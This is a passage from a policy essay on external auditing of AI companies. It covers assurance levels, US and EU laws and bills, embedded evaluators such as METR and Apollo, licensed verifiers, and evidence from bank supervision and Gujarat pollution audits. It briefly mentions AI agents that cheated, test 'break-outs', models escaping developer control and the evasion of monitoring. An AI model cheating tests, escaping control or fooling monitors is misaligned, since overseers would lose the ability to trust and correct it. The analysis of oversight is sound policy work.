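| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of favorable results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
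| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

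When they wrote in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were very unsure about both dates.

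The most important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because at AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors look for mistakes and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. People who distrust AI companies mostly worry about deception, so an AAL-2 audit may not reassure them, however careful it is. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the worst, such as two rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

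Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

An auditor may choose the wrong model when a company runs many. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that was mainly behind the Hugging Face attack, so an audit limited to its public products would have missed the most dangerous model. The company may also change the system's settings after the test. Parts that passed separate tests may be unsafe when combined, as Vaid's cheating agents showed. A company may also protect its public service well but its research computers badly. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

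These are good reasons to look beyond the model, but findings about a whole company are harder to check than findings about one system. Anyone with similar access could repeat AISI's Zero Energy runs and compare the counts, whereas two competent auditors might interview the same employees and disagree about whether the company has a good safety culture. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organizations that evaluate AI and might gain business from the proposal. The most useful audit of a company would probably include narrow, repeatable findings and explain how the auditor used them to judge the company as a whole.

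The proposed audit is also limited to the company. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, security, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It leaves out what Brundage and colleagues call structural risks, including economic transformation and the slow loss of skills as people rely on AI. They don't object to auditing those risks, but they didn't design their framework to do so. Every leading developer could therefore earn an AAL-4 report with no serious findings while people gradually lost influence over their economy and government.

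### What the laws regulate

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, including uses in hiring, policing and essential public services (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the requirements before it goes on the market or into service, and again after a "substantial change". The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which may have thousands of uses.

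American states have focused on regulating developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028. An annual audit suits a company's procedures better than its products, because products change faster and an audit of them would soon be out of date.

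Each approach misses cases that the other would catch. A welfare tool like Amsterdam's would probably count as high-risk in the EU, but a law about frontier developers would not cover it because the software was simple and a city built it. A rule that applies when a product goes on the market would have come too late for OpenAI's research prototype, which did its damage inside an experiment. A rule for developers can cover such experiments if lawmakers write it that way.

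The laws also differ in the harms they cover. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers misuse, unintended behavior and security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and they omit emotional dependence. An auditor who checks only compliance will tend to miss whatever the law doesn't cover.

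Congress had passed none of the proposals in the next table by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) lists the next four, and *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the charter plan.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
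|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the government block dangerous models, after evaluation by independent verification organizations; no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan has revised it; the Republican who co-led the original is not formally on the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Sen. Adam Schiff has introduced it |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
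| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a means of shutdown and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use | Members of both parties have introduced it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department sets safeguards | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have introduced it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set standards for tracking and controlling agents that work without supervision | Rep. Mike Lawler is sponsoring it |
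| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require developers to report security breaches and other incidents | Rep. Nathaniel Moran is advancing it |
| National AI Charter Act | Require AI companies to obtain a public charter, with conditions on their boards and ownership | Framework only; not introduced |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Require outside reviews of the largest developers and let the government ask a judge to halt a model | Private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress |

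The first three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. This differs markedly from a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have suspended some state rules for three years, according to the Roll Call headline *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The SAFE AI Act covers the most, because it would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally as well as before release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the models they were written for might be obsolete by then.

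Anthropic's bill would override some state laws. It would let the government halt a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Lawmakers may find the company's technical knowledge useful, but relying on it is the dependence that Hatheway warns about. Nobody without Anthropic's records can easily judge whether those limits fit the danger or the company's interests.

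Passing any of these bills will be difficult. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes, but that a veto would be hard to overcome without weakening the rules.

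The White House or the states may therefore be the first to bring about widespread audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, President Trump's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A developer could meet that deadline by hiring a firm for a three-week review of one product, so the effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress, partly because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

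### When the bank supervisors left

Even a thorough audit is of little use if it doesn't change how companies behave. This is hard to study because regulators usually pay most attention to the companies that already worry them. An office move in 1983 gave economists a rare chance to separate the effect of oversight from the regulators' reasons for it.

Savings and loan associations were American institutions that took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. In 1983, the regional office that supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas politicians had sought the move since the 1950s for reasons unrelated to the institutions' health. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found that 37 of the 48 employees in the office's supervision division resigned instead of moving, leaving two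 field agents for almost 500 institutions. Examinations fell by 28 percent, and many of the rest took part of a day instead of several days, although the federal rules stayed the same.

Kandrac and Schlusche studied the federally chartered institutions and measured how much of their assets they put into riskier property investments, such as construction loans and commercial real estate. They then made this comparison:

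effect of lost supervision = change in the affected district − change elsewhere

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected savings institutions nationwide. The share of risky investments rose by about 5 percentage points more in the affected district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points more after adjusting for the local economy and the institutions' finances. The gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of inspections, and the gap stopped growing.

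Seven points was a lot for institutions with so little capital. Their tangible net worth (assets minus debts, excluding intangibles such as goodwill) averaged less than 1 percent of total assets. An average institution that lost a seventh of those extra investments would have had nothing left. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the lapse in supervision made failures more likely. Insolvent institutions also stayed open longer, which raised the cost of their failures to the government insurance fund and ultimately to taxpayers.

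Supervision is the most likely cause of the extra lending. The district's economy depended partly on oil, which could also have explained it, but savings institutions in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Leaving out Texas gave nearly the same result. Commercial banks in the district, which answered to other supervisors, showed no similar pattern.

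The study is good evidence that outside oversight is more than a ritual. Companies did adapt, as Paz would expect, but they adapted to the lack of supervision by taking more risk. The same written rules restrained them less when supervisors rarely visited.

Not every AI audit can be expected to have the same effect. Regulators already knew that construction loans were risky and could find them in standard financial reports, while AI companies publish no comparable figure for how dangerous their models are. The supervisors could also contact an institution's board and press for corrections, which many AI evaluators cannot do.

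The district also lost two kinds of oversight at once. Examiners checked whether the accounts met technical rules but had no authority to demand changes. Supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers, and their numbers fell much further than the examiners' did. The study cannot show which loss mattered more. If it was the loss of supervisors, an annual AI audit that only checks compliance may achieve less than the 1980s results suggest.

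### Preparing for what gets through

Audits are meant to stop a danger before it reaches the public. Societal resilience means preparing hospitals, electricity networks, courts and other institutions to cope when audits fail. RAND (2026), a research organization, defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and wants it to be the central goal of AI policy.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want resilience to become central and call it the most neglected defense today. They still expect organizations to set the pace of change and highly capable models to remain widely available. If such models do remain widely available, a regulator who inspects a few large developers will miss many of the people who could do harm, including anyone who downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. A company that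 repairs its software quickly is better protected whichever model an attacker uses.

Audits are still necessary. Kapoor and colleagues favor a "broad portfolio of defenses", of which making models behave as intended is only one part. Audits also help people know what to prepare for. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra gave British companies a reason to strengthen their networks before open-weight models reach the same level. Without outside tests, the companies would have had to rely on the developer's account or wait for an attack.

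RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a series of crisis games in which former officials and others reached a similar view. They played government policymakers during a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about AI. The resulting recommendations include both more government insight into AI development and more resilient communities. The games show what experienced people thought they would need, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether those measures work.

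Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulating damage helps show how the two defenses fit together. In the earlier invented model, AI does *d* units of damage each year, institutions repair a fraction *r* of the total, and society collapses if the total reaches 50. Left to itself, the total approaches

long-run damage = *d* / *r*

With 5 units of new damage and a repair rate of 8 percent, total damage rises toward 62.5, and society collapses before it gets there. If audits reduced new damage to 3 units, the total would settle at 37.5. If greater resilience raised the repair rate to 12 percent instead, it would settle at about 42. Both changes together would bring it to 25 and leave far more room for a sudden shock.

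Governments with limited money may have to choose whether to improve resilience or outside audits first. Resilience is the better choice against open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and against structural harms that company audits leave out. It would do little against a shock that society could not survive, such as the one MIRI expects from superintelligence. Somebody would have to prevent it, and an outside auditor with access to the developer's records would have a better chance of seeing it coming.

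## Whether evaluators placed inside companies stay independent

AI companies used to show outside evaluators very little. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reports that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to disclose its findings outside the companies and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. An evaluator who works inside a company sees far more, but may come to depend on the company for access, money or goodwill, and hesitate to publish bad news.

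Two numbers capture the trade-off:

chance that the public learns of a problem = *F* × *R*

An evaluator informs the public of a problem only by finding it and then reporting it openly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside evaluator finds 20 percent of serious problems and reports 95 percent of those, so the public learns of 19 percent. If an evaluator inside the company finds 70 percent and reports 60 percent of those, the public learns of 42 percent. But if dependence on the company lowers the share reported to 25 percent, the public learns of only 17.5 percent, which is less than it would learn from the outside evaluator.

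Evaluators who work closely with a company can help it fix problems the public never hears about. According to CNA, METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI reported fixing those that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

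### From pledges to contracts

On September 12, after the summer's test break-outs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. As a first step, he promised to bring in **embedded evaluators**, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects them to observe models during training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised "employee-like access" too.

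Later that month, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". CNBC (2026) reports that the accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledges did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

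Companies then settled these questions in private negotiations. According to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

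The table compares their terms with those of METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic. It draws on NDTV, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
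| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
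| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models and OpenAI's own tests of how they behave | Findings, but no results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | General findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the broadest view at Anthropic, where it can follow a suspicion from one team's records to another's. At OpenAI, each assessor has agreed in advance what to examine. An assessor can answer the agreed question honestly and still miss the company's worst problem if the question doesn't cover it. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misaligned behavior METR had proposed. Thezvi says that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although Transluce hopes to study in 2027 how test results affect decisions to release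 a model.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. That is plausible because the accord requires so little, but the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Without access to those messages, an employee would struggle to learn what colleagues were worried about.

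OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A specialist with a narrow assignment may also find more within it than a generalist would. Companies have reason to keep some secrets, since evaluators may also work for their rivals. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for this reason, and that METR keeps the team's work at Anthropic separate even from other METR researchers who collaborate with the company.

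Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much about what outsiders examine. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses, but the article's main criticisms rest on terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published.

### Whom the evaluators can talk to

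Employees often know about a problem before it appears in any document. Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about their manager may not want the company to arrange the meeting.

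Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors but also gives it some control over testimony that no document supports. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know something was missing.

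A dispute over dismissals has made these rules more sensitive. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been its technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The company said the three had broken its rules for accessing and handling sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors, CNBC reports.

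Both accounts of the dismissals could be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator too much may break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the employees shared and what their instructions were. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly. An employee who does not know what they could be fired for saying has good reason to say very little, even in an approved interview. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing the rule and promising not to punish anyone who speaks to an evaluator in good faith.

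METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. This arrangement is better in principle, but no employee has yet publicly tested it by making a serious accusation.

### Money and other business

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which it defines as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, fits this standard poorly. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded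 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Critics are right to worry more about the joint business than the fee. Accenture helps companies and governments use AI. If its evaluators published a report that made customers wary of Claude, Accenture might lose sales too. But it has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic, while a small evaluator might not survive losing its one large customer. Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, is leading the evaluation work, but giving the work to a subsidiary does not change who profits from the partnership.

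Anthropic defends the payment on the grounds that the work is urgent, and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could greatly increase the number of people who know how to examine AI, but it could also make the field more dependent on one developer.

METR is more financially independent. It takes no funding from the leading AI companies, although they give it free access to their models, and it did not accept payment for its Hugging Face investigation. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence from Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. METR's financial independence does not resolve that objection. Comparing its reports on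 Anthropic with its reports on OpenAI would be a better test, but METR lacks the similar access to both companies that a fair comparison requires.

A nonprofit evaluator also depends on AI companies for continued access. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and only these companies can let the nonprofit study the most advanced models.

### An unwelcome finding that few can check

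METR's November 5 reports on Anthropic offer some evidence on whether an evaluator with deep access will publish unwelcome findings. The project behind them began before the embedded program and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), ran from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed staff and saw confidential information, including training data and results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

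This was awkward for a company that was preparing to go public and whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was even more awkward. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this.

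METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's AI R&D would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

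Companies reasonably worry about revealing secrets to competitors, but redaction weakens the protection against biased evaluators that Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values most. Publishing evidence and methods lets other scientists tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company, whereas readers who see only conclusions have to trust the evaluators' judgment. METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so a different evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. A second team could read the full version and publish whether it agrees, which would reveal the secrets to a few more people but not to the company's competitors.

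Even so, publication rights have improved quickly. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which companies could not veto the report but could withdraw silently before approving any confidential information for publication. Silent withdrawal can mislead readers, because a company with an embarrassing result has the strongest reason to leave. METR's right to reveal that Anthropic has removed something avoids this problem. But the companies granted these rights voluntarily and could offer worse ones next year.

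### What bank examiners can do

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behavior early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks it counts against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

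Six people can find important problems, as small teams have done at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they cannot show that there are no others. Adding evaluators is easier than giving them authority. American bank examiners work for the government. The law entitles them to a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its conduct. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation and can only recommend changes or publish criticism.

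Evaluators such as METR have an advantage over bank examiners because they can warn the public directly. Bank examination reports are confidential, so the public usually learns about a bank's weaknesses only after a formal penalty or a failure. METR's warnings may matter most if investors, customers or lawmakers act on them, because nobody else can force Anthropic to respond.

The bank comparison also shows how working closely with a company can weaken an evaluator's independence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* found that they deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. One employee described seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. These supervisors were paid by a public institution,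 so independent funding was not enough to keep them independent of the banks.

The report relied on interviews after a disaster, when people may exaggerate what they noticed at the time. The study of savings institutions after the 1983 office move doesn't settle the matter either, because their supervisors mostly visited from a regional office. It supports frequent visits by people with authority more than stationing them permanently inside a company.

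Regulators can rotate examiners before loyalties form and restrict the jobs they take afterwards. American law bars some senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their agency. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotation is harder with AI because few people have the necessary skills and each new evaluator needs time to learn how a company works. A body that employed many evaluators could move them between companies, but METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

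### Licensed verifiers and their critics

Some reformers want governments to give private evaluators a formal role. Under the most prominent plan, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses **independent verification organizations (IVOs)**, private bodies that certify developers against those outcomes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which developers choose whether to take part. Those that take part gain more legal certainty and a sign of trust for customers. Several IVOs compete for the work. An IVO can lose its license if its clients fail to achieve the outcomes.

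The plan already has some basis in law. In September, California's governor signed two bills that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported. One creates a framework for IVOs, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability.

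Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, hopes that IVOs can "insulate the facts" from politics. Experts would determine how an AI system performs, and elected officials would decide what to require. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, calls this hope fanciful in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, pointing out that the evidence for vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics.

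Freedman's hope is modest if it means only that officials should not be able to change a test result. But deciding what to test takes political as well as technical judgment, as Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure did. The science of advanced AI is also too young for the government to set an outcome and leave experts to measure it. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise for anyone to clearly verify or disprove.

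Scholl's main objection is that IVOs would face the same incentives as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into investments and paid the agencies to grade them. If one agency would not give a bundle the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies earned money at once, while penalties for bad ratings came many years later and never threatened their survival. Like IVOs, the agencies had government certification. Scholl expects IVOs to compete in the same way, by offering developers the fastest and cheapest review that the rules allow.

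Freedman shares some of this concern. He told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff", and he sees government oversight as the remedy. But a government can revoke a license only if it finds out that a certificate was wrong. It may learn quickly about a faulty filter, but if a model has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless IVO could certify it for years without any visible failure.

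AI Frontiers proposes relying on insurers instead. If developers had to buy liability insurance, an insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money, so it would have reason to send capable inspectors and charge reckless companies more. That would make insurers better suited to the job than rating agencies, which lose little when they are wrong. Insurance works best for harms that are fairly common and that courts can attribute to a company, such as security breaches.

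Insurance works less well for the worst harms, because an insurer can lose only what it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected $1 billion a year. An insurer with $50 billion has an expected loss of only $50 million a year, so it might charge far too little. Developers would also look for the cheapest policy, much as banks looked for the most favorable rating. Insurance would also do nothing about a gradual loss of influence for which nobody could sue.

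### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to randomly place about half of 473 plants under new rules and leave the others under the old ones.

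| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a fee it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checking | Little systematic checking | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the old system, audit reports were largely worthless. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, while the repeated measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the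 improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

Truthful reports also led the plants to pollute less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a modest reduction given how much emissions varied between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The trial strongly supports the package of changes, but because it introduced them together, it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fund, or whether either would have worked if auditors had not expected someone to repeat their measurements. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same result.

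Some of the package would transfer to AI fairly easily. A levy on developers could fund the evaluators, so that no developer paid its own evaluators. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests or reread a sample of the training logs. Neither is standard practice yet. METR already takes no fees from the companies it examines, but those companies still choose whether to invite it, and redactions prevent most outsiders from repeating its analysis.

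Random assignment is harder because only a few organizations can examine the leading AI companies, and companies will resist giving their secrets to one they have not vetted. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a ready supply of auditors. A regulator could draw at random from a short list of evaluators that had already passed security checks. Even with only three evaluators on the list, a developer could not count on getting the friendliest. Scholl worries that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's might address this, because it let auditors earn more by being right without having to please a client.

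That bonus depended on knowing the right answer. An engineer could return to a chimney and measure the smoke again, but nobody can make a similar check on whether a model would resist human control next year. For narrower questions, a regulator could hide known flaws in a test model and pay evaluators according to how many they find. This would reward skill at finding flaws but reveal less about whether an evaluator would report one in a real model that the developer was about to sell. Even an honest report would have less effect than in Gujarat, where the regulator could shut a plant down.
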